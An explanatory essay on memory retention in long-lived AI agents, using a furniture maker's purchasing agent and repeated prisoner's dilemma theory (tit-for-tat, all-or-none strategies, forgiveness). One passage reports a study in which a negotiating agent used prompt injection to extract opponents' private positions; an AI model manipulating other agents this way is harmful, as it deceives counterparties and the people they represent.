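# How much long-lived AI agents should remember about past partners

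## What it means for an agent to remember a partner

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks an action, such as sending a message or placing an order, reads the result and picks the next action. Some agents now work for months at a time and repeatedly deal with the same customers, suppliers and other agents. Their designers can let them keep a full record of what a partner did, only the recent part, a summary, or nothing.

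Suppose a purchasing agent at a furniture maker has ordered hinges every week for a year from the same supplier, where another agent handles sales. Of the 52 deliveries in the log, 51 came on time and one, in the fourth month, came nine days late. The supplier's agent now proposes a larger contract with part of the money up front. The purchasing agent could refuse or ask for a discount because of the late delivery, or it could ignore the delay. Before that, its designers must decide whether the agent should still see an eight-month-old entry at all and, more generally, how much it should remember about partners it will keep dealing with.

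The furniture maker is invented, but the situation is fairly ordinary. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators that make binding deals with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In *Project Deal*, an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, AI agents represented both buyer and seller in an office marketplace for a week. The testing firm Andon Labs has built a benchmark in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The problems it has to handle include adversarial suppliers and late or failed deliveries, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

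### Stored, seen and used

People use the word "memory" for the log itself, for the part of the log that the agent reads before it decides, and for the influence of that part on the decision. A formula from Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, helps to keep these apart. Slightly simplified, it runs:

action = π(input, R(M, input), goals)

Here M is the store, meaning everything the system has kept. The input is whatever has just arrived, say this week's price quote. R is the reading step, which picks some part of M and hands it to the model, and π is the model, which turns all this into an action. A second formula covers what happens afterwards:

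new M = U(old M, input, action, outcome, reward)

U is the writing step. It can add the latest event to the store, summarise, merge entries, settle contradictions or delete. The retention policy is the part of U that determines what the system stores about a partner, in what form, for how long, and when it erases that information.

M is what the agent has stored, and R(M, input) is what it sees. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) makes the same distinction between the whole repository and the part retrieved for one decision. Influence is how much the action would change if the visible record were different. It has no symbol in the formula because it is a property of π. One can test for it by changing the late delivery in the log to a punctual one, leaving everything else the same, and running the agent again several times, since a language model's output varies from run to run. If the terms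 it offers stay the same, the agent had the entry but did not depend on it.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) splits this last part into whether a record enters the agent's reasoning and whether it improves the result. The distinction is useful because a purchasing agent might mention the late delivery in its reasoning and then place the order it would have placed anyway. It might also change its order because of the delivery and get a worse result.

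An agent can store its whole history with a partner and still act on a single round. Suppose the purchasing agent pays promptly if the last delivery was on time and pays late if it was not. Even if all 52 entries are stored and in view, the supplier could not tell if the other 51 were erased. Suppose another agent keeps only one bit per supplier, "has been late at least once", and never pays promptly again once that bit is set. This agent stores almost nothing, yet an event from the first month can affect what it does in the twelfth, so it would be odd to say that either agent simply has more memory.

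"Memory length" therefore means here the number of past rounds an agent can consult when it decides. Some papers call it history length. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied this number in games of up to 500 rounds, where language models saw only the last 0 to 80. When an agent with a memory length of 80 makes its choice in round 300, it can't see the first 219 rounds. Those rounds may still affect its choice, because the 80 it does see are partly reactions to them. For example, a quarrel that began in round 200 may still be going on in round 300, when the agent can no longer see what started it.

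### Where a language-model agent keeps its past

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use does not change them. Everything specific to the current job has to be in the context window as text. The context window is the input that the model can read at one time, and it holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of any actions. Its contents are lost when the session ends, so the model opens the next negotiation as though it had never dealt with the supplier, unless another part of the system provides the history again. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* likewise says that each session of its coding agent, Claude Code, "begins with a fresh context window".

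*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that resetting an agent after each episode makes the past irrelevant, so a designer only has to check the current episode to know whether the agent will behave well. A purchasing agent that resets cannot hold a past dispute against a supplier or be misled by a false entry planted in an earlier episode, but it also cannot notice that the same supplier has been late every month. The paper reserves the name "always-on" for agents whose behaviour depends on state from earlier interactions, whether or not the program runs around the clock.

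The simplest way to give an agent a past is to put earlier exchanges back into its context window. A sliding window keeps the most recent exchanges word for word and drops the rest. A rolling summary periodically condenses the older ones, and rare events get lost in the process. In Du's example, an agent handles 50 interactions a day, and after a week its 350 exchanges have gone through at least three rounds of summarising. An instruction that appeared once, on the first day, may survive the first round and be gone by the third. One late delivery in 52 could be lost the same way. A summary could also reduce the year to "has had delivery problems", which keeps the incident but omits its date and the 51 deliveries that went fine.

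Larger context windows delay the need to summarise, but the window still doesn't last beyond the session. A model can also overlook material that is in the window. Du cites experiments in which models recalled material from the middle of a long input less reliably than material near either end.

Other systems keep the past outside the window, in text files, databases or searchable stores, and bring parts of it in when needed. The form of the store determines which questions the agent can use it to answer. Many stores turn each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and return the entries closest to the query. This works well for finding similar incidents but poorly for counting how often a supplier was late in the last ninety days, which the agent can do exactly with a table of dated records. Frequency and recency matter a lot in a record of a partner's conduct, so a table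 looks like the better choice.

When an agent's memory store holds more than the agent reads, entries can go unseen in many ways. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes at the start of a session. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the agent a directory of files and lets the agent decide when to open them. In an example from *Memorix* (2026), a rule file in a subdirectory takes effect only when the agent works with files there. In a searchable store, an old entry can rank so low that no query retrieves it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* calls "functional forgetting". Old entries can also have too much influence. Ding and colleagues describe months-old summaries that override fresh evidence because they match the query better. Both problems arise without anyone deciding what the agent should forget or emphasize.

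Developers can also train the model further on its own experience, which stores that experience in the weights. The agent then doesn't depend on a retrieval step that could miss it, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* notes that tracing or deleting a single record becomes much harder. Training would be an odd way to store a single event, such as one supplier's late delivery.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

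Explaining what this memory is good for requires a model of what partners can do to each other. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The literature on it is very large; a Google Scholar search in 2018 returned 49,600 results, according to *Prisoner's Dilemma* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without knowing the other's choice. For the supplier, cooperating might mean shipping sound hinges on time, and for the buyer, paying in full and on time. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell:

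| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator (the temptation), R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection, and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A player who cares only about its own payoff therefore defects whatever it expects the other to do, and two such players get 1 each when they could have had 3. Repeated play also requires that 2R exceed T + S (here 6 against 5), so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

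Memory is useless if the game is played only once. In theory, it is also useless if the players know in advance how many rounds they will play. Both players defect in the last round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981) therefore assumes that the players do not know which meeting is their last. After each round they meet again with probability w, the continuation probability. The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so the value of 0.99 that Liu and colleagues used would give 100 rounds on average if they had set no upper limit.

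When there is no fixed last round, cooperating can earn more than defecting. Suppose the supplier cooperates until the buyer defects once, and then defects forever. A buyer who always cooperates earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − w). A buyer who defects earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when w is 1/2 or more. At w = 0.9, the expected totals are 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting.

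A milder supplier, one that just repeats the buyer's last move, gives the buyer less reason to cooperate. The buyer's best way to cheat is now to alternate, defecting for 5, accepting a 0 as punishment, and defecting again. That yields 5/(1 − w²), and cooperation matches it only when w reaches 2/3, so milder punishment requires a longer expected future to sustain cooperation. At w = 0.9, the alternating buyer gets about 26 against 30 for cooperating, a much thinner margin than under harsher punishment.

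Cooperation is still not certain, because if both players always defect, neither gains by changing strategy alone, however large w is. When self-interested players do keep cooperating, they do so because each expects the other to respond to a defection, and a player can respond only to a defection it still has on record.

Five strategies will come up repeatedly. The last column shows what each one plays against a partner whose moves over seven rounds are C D C C D C C.

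| Strategy | Rule | What it must know | Its moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Play C | Nothing | C C C C C C C |
| Always defect | Play D | Nothing | D D D D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat | Start with C, then copy the partner's last move | The partner's last move | C C D C C D C |
| Grim trigger | Play C until the partner defects, then D forever | Whether the partner has ever defected | C C D D D D D |
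| Win-stay, lose-shift | Start with C; repeat the last move after earning 5 or 3, switch after 1 or 0 | Its own last move and payoff | C C D D D C C |

Win-stay, lose-shift is the least obvious. The partner's defection in round 2 leaves it with 0, so it switches to D. The partner cooperates in rounds 3 and 4, which earns it 5 each time, so it keeps playing D. When the partner defects again in round 5, it gets 1 and switches back to C.

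The partner in the table follows a script, and always defecting scores best against a script, with 27 points to tit-for-tat's 19. Keeping track of a partner helps when the partner reacts to how it is treated, but by itself it does not raise the score here.

Grim trigger shows why storage and influence need separate names. *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, a set of University of Helsinki lecture notes, classes it as a strategy with infinite memory, one that "never forgets and never forgives". Yet an agent can run it with one bit, which records whether its partner has ever defected. If the agent instead sees only its partner's last ten moves, it goes back to cooperating after ten rounds without a new defection, because it can no longer see a reason to keep punishing. A designer who chooses that window has changed the strategy, perhaps without meaning to.

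### What the game leaves out

Hinges can arrive an hour late, nine days late, or on time with a tenth of them bent. Before any of the five strategies can run, someone has to decide which of these deliveries count as cooperation (C) and which as defection (D), and that decision may matter more than the choice of strategy. This is also a reason to store the date and the damage and apply the label later, since an agent can label a delivery from those details at any time but can't recover them from the label.

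Unlike the players in the basic game, a supplier's agent can send messages. It can say that a port was closed, apologise, or promise priority on the next order, and any of this might rightly change what a late delivery means. But the partner writes these messages itself, so they are a different kind of evidence from a delivery date, and they can even be used to attack the agent that reads them. PYMNTS describes a study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro of MIT. One successful agent in the study got its opponents to reveal their private positions by prompt injection, which means inserting text that the other model treats as an instruction.

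If a partner has settled a breach of contract, the agent's record should include the settlement as well as the breach. Otherwise, a buyer might pay a supplier's next invoice late when the supplier has already paid a penalty for those nine days, punishing the same fault twice. Where courts or a platform enforce the terms, the agent depends less on its own memory to keep the partner honest.

Finally, a player in the basic game cannot leave. In the same study, opposing agents routinely walked away from one built to win by ruthless tactics, and warm agents consistently did better than cold ones. When leaving is possible, a long punishment does less harm to the one who punishes, because the furniture maker can buy its hinges elsewhere instead of exchanging retaliation with the supplier for months. It still needs to remember which supplier it left, or it may sign up with the same firm again next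 year. If only one firm makes the hinge, the buyer cannot realistically leave, and the plain repeated game describes its position fairly well.

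## How far back a strategy needs to look

An agent that sees only the last round can be in one of four situations, since each side either cooperated or defected. Game theorists therefore write a memory-one strategy as four numbers:

(p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD)

A strategy that looks back one round can be written as four probabilities of cooperating next, (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD). The first letter is the agent's own last move and the second is its partner's, so p_CD applies when the agent cooperated and its partner defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), win-stay-lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1), and always defect is (0, 0, 0, 0). A probability between 0 and 1 means the agent leaves that decision to chance.

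Grim trigger also fits, as (1, 0, 0, 0), which is surprising for a strategy that never forgives. An agent that has begun to punish sees that its own last move was D, which is enough under this rule to make it defect again, so its last move replaces the stored bit. But if the agent defects once by accident, it can't tell the accident from a punishment, and it goes on to punish a partner that did nothing wrong.

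To look back n rounds, an agent needs a probability of cooperating for every possible history of those rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4ⁿ histories. A deterministic strategy leaves nothing to chance, so each of its probabilities is 0 or 1. Even the number of deterministic strategies grows so fast with n that simulations soon cannot explore them all, as Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017) point out in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*. Researchers therefore often study smaller families of strategies. A reactive-n strategy looks only at the partner's last n moves, and a counting strategy looks only at how many of those n moves were cooperative.

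| Rounds remembered | Possible histories | Deterministic memory-n strategies | Reactive only | Counting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 256 | 16 |

A year of weekly hinge orders allows about 2 × 10³¹ histories but only 53 possible counts of punctual deliveries. Nobody can write down a response to each history, so an agent that uses a long history has to summarize it. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) note in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that an agent using a count must store more than the count itself if the window slides. To update "51 of the last 52" next week, the agent must know whether the delivery that drops out was the late one, so it has to keep the individual entries even though it acts only on their sum.

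### Zero rounds, one round, and the theory of bounded recall

An agent with a memory length of zero can cooperate but cannot reciprocate. In the donation game, a partner that cooperates with it gives up c and gets nothing in return, because cooperating doesn't change the agent's next move. A self-interested partner therefore defects every time. Against tit-for-tat, which needs one round of memory, a partner that defects once saves c now but loses b in the next round, which leaves it worse off because b is greater than c.

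The agent has to recall that one round reliably, though. In a simulation from *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, tit-for-tat players remembered each partner's last move only with some probability and otherwise fell back on a default behaviour. Tit-for-tat lost its dominance as soon as recall was less than perfect. An AI agent whose retrieval sometimes misses the latest entry has much the same problem.

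Economists noticed early that remembering one round might be enough for cooperation. In 1978 Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, with help from Jonathan Cave, analyzed the repeated prisoner's dilemma for players who remember only the opponent's last move. Each player then has eight strategies, because there are two possible opening moves, two responses to cooperation and two responses to defection. The three repeatedly eliminated any strategy if another always did at least as well and sometimes did better. This left only tit-for-tat for each player, so both cooperate throughout. Aumann and Sorin describe this work in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (1989) and add that the result was purely computational, with no theory to explain it.

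Aumann and Sorin's own theorem is about a different and easier kind of game. Two players get 2 each if both choose the good option, 1 each if both choose the mediocre one, and nothing if they choose differently. Neither gains from cheating, but both can get stuck on the mediocre option, even if the game is repeated. Aumann and Sorin then suppose that each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an automaton with a fixed strategy and a limited memory. If the game is long enough and the possible automata include every one that always makes the same move, then every equilibrium in which players don't randomise gives them close to 2 each.

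The proof depends on players being willing to experiment. One player can stubbornly choose the good option, as a simple automaton would, and the other will want to find out what it is dealing with. If automata could have unlimited memories, one wrong move while experimenting might bring punishment forever, so a cautious player would not try. This is the basis for the paper's remark that "People must be willing to forget past grievances". The theorem does not always support that remark, because it limits the memory of the imagined automaton, not the rational player's, and does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where each side would most like to defect on a cooperator.

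The folk theorem of repeated games states that sufficiently patient players can sustain, in equilibrium, any average payoffs that leave each player better off than the worst the others could force on it. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009) proved in *Repeated games with one-memory* that this still holds when everyone remembers only the previous round. Their proof requires a rich set of possible moves and, with only two players, common punishments.

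The theorem depends heavily on the rich set of moves. A buyer that can pay any amount could settle one invoice at $1,000.00 and another at $1,000.03, and both sides could read the extra three cents as "two rounds of punishment left". The most recent round then encodes the whole history. So the theorem shows that the record can be short, but it hardly shows that the players can do without the information about earlier rounds.

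Players can't use such a code if their only actions are C and D. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011), in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, report that remembering one round may then support no efficient outcome, however patient the players are. They prove that some finite number of rounds is always enough to get close to any payoffs the folk theorem allows, and that the number depends on how close the payoffs must be.

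If players remember only a sliding window of recent rounds, a threat of endless punishment can fail to be credible, however long the window is. Suppose two players take turns exploiting each other, and both threaten to defect forever if anyone breaks the pattern. Suppose also that a breach is now the oldest round in the window, and all later rounds happen to fit the pattern. Both players should still be defecting as punishment. But the player whose turn it would be to cooperate can do so. Its partner defects, as the punishment requires, so the round fits the pattern. By the next round the breach has left the window, and the players go back to taking turns.

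Barlo and colleagues solve this with signal sequences, which they compare to rituals. These are short runs of moves that the players repeat from time to time so that anyone can tell from the window which phase they are in. An AI agent can solve it more easily by storing a note that a punishment is under way and when it ends.

These results assume that players see each other's moves correctly. Barlo and colleagues note that when players see only a noisy public signal, bounded memory can severely restrict the possible equilibria. They cite a prisoner's dilemma by Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota in which, for some parameters, constant defection is the only symmetric equilibrium under bounded memory, though unlimited memory allows others. Even where the theorems apply, they show only that a cooperative equilibrium exists.

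### All-or-none strategies

Hilbe and colleagues set three requirements for a good strategy that remembers the last k rounds. It should keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, return to cooperation soon after a mistake, and respond to a defection by immediately defecting for k rounds. They proved that, apart from strategies that behave equivalently, only one family meets these requirements. A strategy in this family, which they call all-or-none (AONₖ), cooperates only if the two players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds. For k = 1, this is win-stay, lose-shift.

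Suppose the buyer and the supplier both use AON₂ and the buyer pays one invoice late by mistake:

| Round | Buyer | Supplier | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | The last two rounds matched |
| 2 | D | C | The buyer makes a mistake |
| 3 | D | D | The moves differed in round 2 |
| 4 | D | D | Round 2 is still in view |
| 5 | C | C | Rounds 3 and 4 matched |

AON₂ counts mutual defection as a match, so both agents know when to stop punishing and stop at the same time. Each agent must therefore remember its own moves as well as its partner's. A purchasing agent with a perfect log of deliveries but no log of its own payments could not play AON₂.

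The value of a larger k shows up when cooperation is only slightly profitable. In the donation game, two cooperating players earn b − c per round. A player that defects once against AONₖ saves the cost c in that round. Both sides then defect for k rounds, and it earns 0 instead of b − c in each. Defecting doesn't pay if

c ≤ k(b − c), or equivalently b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k

The same condition applies to a partner that always defects. That partner collects b once every k + 1 rounds, when the AONₖ player tries cooperating again, and nothing in between. If a cooperative act costs $10 and is worth $13 to the other side, b/c is 1.3 and k must be at least 4. If b/c is 2 or more, k = 1 is enough.

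With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gains 2 by defecting once and loses 2 in each round of punishment. One round of punishment (k = 1) is therefore only just enough to deter defection, and only if the game never ends. If the probability w of another round is below 1, the game may end before the punishment, so the expected loss is smaller than the gain. Two rounds (k = 2) are enough if w + w² ≥ 1, which holds when w is at least about 0.62.

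Hilbe and colleagues also checked all 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies by computer, with each player making an unintended move 1% of the time. For b/c between 1 and 10, they found 11 that are stable and cooperate almost fully with themselves. Four are equivalent to AON₂, four are equivalent to AON₁, and three are versions of AON₁ that punish after a delay. They also found 15 stable strategies that lead to mutual defection, so players with two rounds of memory can still get stuck defecting.

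A larger k makes mistakes more harmful. If each player errs with probability e per round, about 2e of all rounds contain a mistake. Each mistake spoils that round and the k rounds of punishment after it, so the players lose about 2e(k + 1) of their rounds.

| k | Smallest b/c that sustains cooperation | Rounds lost at 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 12% |

Hilbe and colleagues computed cooperation rates of about 97% for AON₁ and 95% for AON₂ at this error rate. These rates are slightly higher than the table suggests because one of the two players still cooperates in the round with the mistake.

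The approximation overstates the loss when k is large, but the exact loss is still large. An AONₖ player intends to cooperate only if both players made the same move in each of the last k rounds. With 1% errors, the probability of this is about 0.98ᵏ. For k = 80, the longest history that Liu and colleagues gave their language models, it is about 20%. Two agents using the all-or-none rule with a history that long would spend most of their time punishing each other for accidents. Among AONₖ strategies, the best is the one with the smallest k that makes defection unprofitable.

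A longer memory doesn't have to mean a harsher punishment, however. Glynatsi and colleagues worked out which counting strategies are partner strategies, meaning that they cooperate fully with themselves and no opponent can do better than by cooperating. If the partner defected d times in the last n rounds, the agent may cooperate with a probability of at most

1 − (d/n)(c/b)

and with d = 0 it must cooperate for certain. Take n = 52 and b/c = 2. After a single late delivery, the furniture maker cooperates with a probability of about 0.99 instead of 1 until that delivery leaves the window a year later. This looks like nothing, but it is enough. In each of the 52 rounds the supplier loses, on average, b × c/(52b), or c/52. Over the year this adds up to c, exactly what it saved by defecting.

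The same sum works for any n, so a longer window spreads a fixed punishment over more rounds. The formula assumes a game without errors. Glynatsi and colleagues show that almost all of their partner strategies stay close to equilibrium when errors are very rare, but they don't determine which strategies qualify at higher error rates.

### What evolves in simulations

A strategy can be stable even if players never come to adopt it. To see which strategies take hold, researchers simulate populations, usually in the same way. Everyone starts with the same strategy, often "always defect". One player then switches to a random strategy. Strategies that earn more tend to spread, so the new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one is introduced. After millions of these switches, the researchers measure how much the population cooperated on average.

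Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, studied what changes when players remember their own last move as well as their partner's, using 100 players and a 1% error rate. With only the four deterministic reactive strategies, which remember just the partner's move, the population spent 61.9% of its time at always defect in their main example. Tit-for-tat could invade the defectors, but mistakes between two tit-for-tat players led to long feuds, so unconditional cooperators replaced them, and defectors then replaced the cooperators. With the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, which remember both moves, win-stay, lose-shift was the most common at low costs of cooperation, with 26.0% of the time against 10.9% for always defect. Its share came close to 100% when selection was strong. At a higher cost the order reversed, with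 26.6% for always defect and 7.8% for win-stay, lose-shift. The reversal came as the cost c approached half the benefit b, close to the threshold for AON₁.

Randomness can partly make up for missing memory. Baek and colleagues also let players cooperate with probabilities between 0 and 1. At low costs, reactive players did better with this option because they could use generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections. Memory-one players did slightly worse, because many of the strategies it added were poor approximations of win-stay, lose-shift.

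In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, remembering two rounds instead of one increased cooperation at the b/c values where their threshold predicts it would. With 100 players, an error rate of 0.1% and 10 million newcomers per run, cooperation among memory-two players rose sharply once b/c passed 1.5, while memory-one players needed a ratio above 2 to cooperate much. The longest-lasting strategies among memory-two players resembled AON₂, although these players could also have used win-stay, lose-shift.

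Glynatsi and colleagues simulated reactive strategies with n = 1, 2 and 3, again with 100 players and with b/c = 2 as the standard case. Longer memory clearly raised cooperation when players could respond to the order of their partner's moves, but much less when they could only count them. Hilbe and colleagues had likewise found that longer memory helped much less when strategies used only counts of both players' moves, over up to three rounds. Their explanation is that memory also helps similar players to coordinate, as the two AON₂ agents do when they stop punishing in the same round, and that this is harder with only a count.

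In the simulations of Glynatsi and colleagues, the successful players also reacted more strongly to a defection in the last round than to a defection two rounds ago. The conditions for being a partner don't require this, because they depend only on the average of the two responses. The difference emerged because random newcomers are never perfect partners, and imperfect partners last longer if they punish promptly.

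According to Glynatsi and colleagues, *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (2016), by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, shows that as memory grows, robust cooperative strategies come to make up a larger share of all possible strategies than those that lead to mutual defection. A new strategy chosen at random is then more likely to be similar to a cooperative one. Glynatsi and colleagues found the same trend among reactive strategies when cooperation requires only a small sacrifice.

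*Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2023) reports less encouraging results. It compares deterministic strategies with up to one and up to three rounds of memory, at an error rate of one in a million. In a population where everyone plays everyone, memory length made little difference. Cooperation remained difficult at b/c = 1.5 even with three rounds, although AON₃ is stable from b/c = 4/3. With eight players and b/c = 6, longer memory lowered cooperation from about 100% to about 80%. Win-stay, lose-shift has no dangerous rivals among the 16 memory-one strategies but has some in the larger set.

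Longer memory greatly increased cooperation when Murase and Baek divided the population into 1,000 pairs. Players competed within their pair and sometimes copied strategies from other pairs. With three rounds of memory, cooperation was close to 100% even when the benefit of cooperating was low, because players could use strategies that cooperate fully with themselves and never earn less than their opponent. With one round, cooperation was moderate.

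Murase and Baek also let memory length evolve. Newcomers remembered between 0 and 3 rounds of each player's moves, so the average would have been 1.5 if length made no difference. The average was below 1.5 where cooperation was rare and above it where cooperation was common. In the paired population, players' memory of their partner's moves approached three rounds under some conditions and was longer than their memory of their own. Murase and Baek see little reason to go beyond three rounds, because the best strategies become so rare as memory grows that random search would hardly ever find them. At memory three, they make up about 4 in 10 million strategies.

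These results conflict less than they seem to. Hilbe and colleagues drew probabilities at random, while Murase and Baek drew deterministic rules and made sure that short-memory rules came up often. The two studies' error rates also differed by a factor of 1,000. The strategies that evolve evidently depend a lot on which newcomers are introduced, which the researchers chose.

### Remembering payoffs is a different matter

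In these simulations, players remember only the last few moves, but when they decide whose strategy to copy, they compare average earnings over every game anyone has played. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023) examined this second kind of memory in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*. Their players always responded only to the partner's last move, but the study varied how many of their own past payoffs players used to compare strategies.

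With complete payoff memory, the population cooperated 52% of the time at b/c = 3 and 98% at b/c = 10. When players compared only the payoff from their last round, it cooperated 37% and 51% of the time. A single payoff is a poor guide because a defector whose partner has just forgiven it looks very successful. If players compare only last-round payoffs and selection is strong, cooperation survives only if they forgive fewer than about half of all defections, however valuable cooperation is. With two or three recent payoffs, cooperation quickly approached the level for complete memory.

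The finding that "two or three interactions are nearly enough" is about evaluating strategies. It would apply to a developer reviewing an agent's results to decide whether to change its instructions. It doesn't support deleting all but three entries from a supplier's record.

### From evolved strategies to designed agents

Only some of the reasoning above applies to the furniture maker's agent, which did not evolve in a population of 100. The payoff comparisons still hold. If a partner gains c by defecting and then loses k(b − c), defecting is a bad idea whether the agent's rule evolved or was designed. But the partner or its designers must be able to work this out or learn it, and enough rounds must remain for the punishment to matter. The agent's designers also need a rough estimate of b/c, which is given in the games. The losses from mistakes also carry over if the agents err at about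 the assumed rate.

Arguments about random search don't carry over to designed agents. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that evolutionary models often restrict the set of strategies to keep the mathematics manageable, and the simulations then draw from what is left. A designer can write down a strategy that random search would find once in millions of attempts. The growing share of cooperative strategies in Stewart and Plotkin's work and the rarity that made Murase and Baek stop at three rounds therefore give an engineer little guidance on how long to make the memory window.

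Part of the case for longer memory also rests on a danger that a single firm may not face. Hilbe and colleagues note that an agent with one round of memory can resist defectors just as well as AONₖ if it forgives each defection with probability 1/(k + 1), since it then punishes a constant defector for k rounds on average. In the simulations, however, unconditional cooperators can gradually replace these forgiving players, and defectors then exploit the cooperators. A firm's purchasing agent doesn't become an unconditional cooperator just because others have. But if firms keep copying the agents that did well last quarter, and the most trusting agents did well because nobody was cheating, a whole market could drift toward unconditional cooperation.

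The least safe assumption seems to be that both sides follow the same rule. The populations in these simulations are nearly always uniform, and all-or-none strategies rely on this to resume cooperating after a mistake. Suppose the buyer uses AON₂ and the supplier AON₁. After one mistake, both defect for a round. The supplier then sees a match and cooperates, but the buyer can still see the mistake and defects. This new mismatch makes both defect again, and the cycle repeats until another mistake breaks it. At 1% errors, that takes about 100 rounds on average, while a new mistake disrupts cooperation about every 50 rounds. The two agents would therefore cooperate only about a third of the time, although each would do well with a copy of itself. Two companies that choose their agents' windows independently could easily end up with this problem.

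Agents that interact might not want the same memory length. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) studied players with unequal memory capacities. They found that players with more complex strategies often lose out to those with simpler ones, even though everyone does best if all players use the more complex set. Choosing how much to remember is therefore a kind of social dilemma, which a firm would miss if it tested its agent only against copies of that agent.

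## Mistakes, retaliation and forgiveness

An agent can defect without meaning to. A payment run fails overnight, or a model misreads the due date on an invoice, and the supplier gets its money late. Suppose the buyer and the supplier both play tit-for-tat, and the buyer makes one such mistake in round 2:

| Round | Buyer | Supplier | Payoffs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | Both start by cooperating |
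| 2 | D | C | 5, 0 | The buyer makes a mistake |
| 3 | C | D | 0, 5 | The supplier copies the mistake |
| 4 | D | C | 5, 0 | The buyer copies the supplier's answer |
| 5 | C | D | 0, 5 | The supplier copies that |

From round 3 on, each player copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting in a retaliation spiral. Each player alternates between 5 and 0 points, averaging 2.5 per round instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

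Only another mistake can break the pattern. If the player who is about to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player who is about to cooperate defects by accident, both defect in every round from then on, until yet another mistake starts the alternation again. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection therefore both give way to alternation, and alternation gives way to each of them half the time. Since a mistake by either player ends any of these phases, they all last equally long on average. The players spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting, so each of them cooperates in half of all rounds and earns

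1/4 × 3 + 1/2 × 2.5 + 1/4 × 1 = 2.25

Making mistakes rarer only delays the decline in cooperation. If each player errs in 1% of rounds, the two cooperate about 81% of the time over the first 52 rounds, but the rate keeps falling towards 50%.

Neither player needs a long memory for this, since each sees only the previous round. By round 4, neither can see the original mistake. Deleting it from every log would not change what they do, because each is reacting to a newer defection.

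The buyer would do better to stop retaliating. Against a tit-for-tat supplier at the same error rate, a buyer that always intends to cooperate earns about 2.96 per round, since each of its mistakes draws only one punishment. Similarly, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) calculated in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that unconditional cooperators could invade a population of tit-for-tat players in a laboratory game with frequent mistakes, in every version where cooperation could be stable. But a buyer that never retaliates has no defence if the supplier starts cheating on purpose, so a rule that lets accidents pass and still punishes cheating would be better.

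### Forgiveness, leniency and forgetting

People often call tit-for-tat forgiving, and in one sense they are right. Forgiveness, as Fudenberg and colleagues use the word, means returning to cooperation after having punished a defection, and both players in the table do this every other round. It doesn't help them, because they do it in different rounds. What they lack is leniency, which means not punishing a first or isolated defection at all. A strategy can have either property without the other:

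| | Returns to cooperation after punishing | Never returns |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes the first defection | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
| Lets the first defection pass | Tit-for-two-tats | Lenient grim |

Tit-for-two-tats defects only if the partner defected in both of the last two rounds. Lenient grim cooperates until two rounds in a row contain a defection by either player, and then defects forever.

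Forgetting means the agent can no longer see the defection. When the hinges come nine days late in the fourth month, a lenient buyer still pays the next invoice on time because the supplier has never been late before. A forgiving buyer pays one invoice late in return and then goes back to paying promptly. A forgetful buyer, which sees only the last ten deliveries, may or may not have punished the supplier at the time, but it pays promptly in the twelfth month because every delivery it can see was on time.

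By then the lenient buyer, the forgiving buyer and the buyer with the short window all behave alike, and the supplier can't tell them apart. If another delivery comes late, the lenient and forgiving buyers can treat it as the second in a year, because they still remember the earlier one even though they don't hold it against the supplier. The buyer with the short window has forgotten the earlier one and has to treat the new one as the first.

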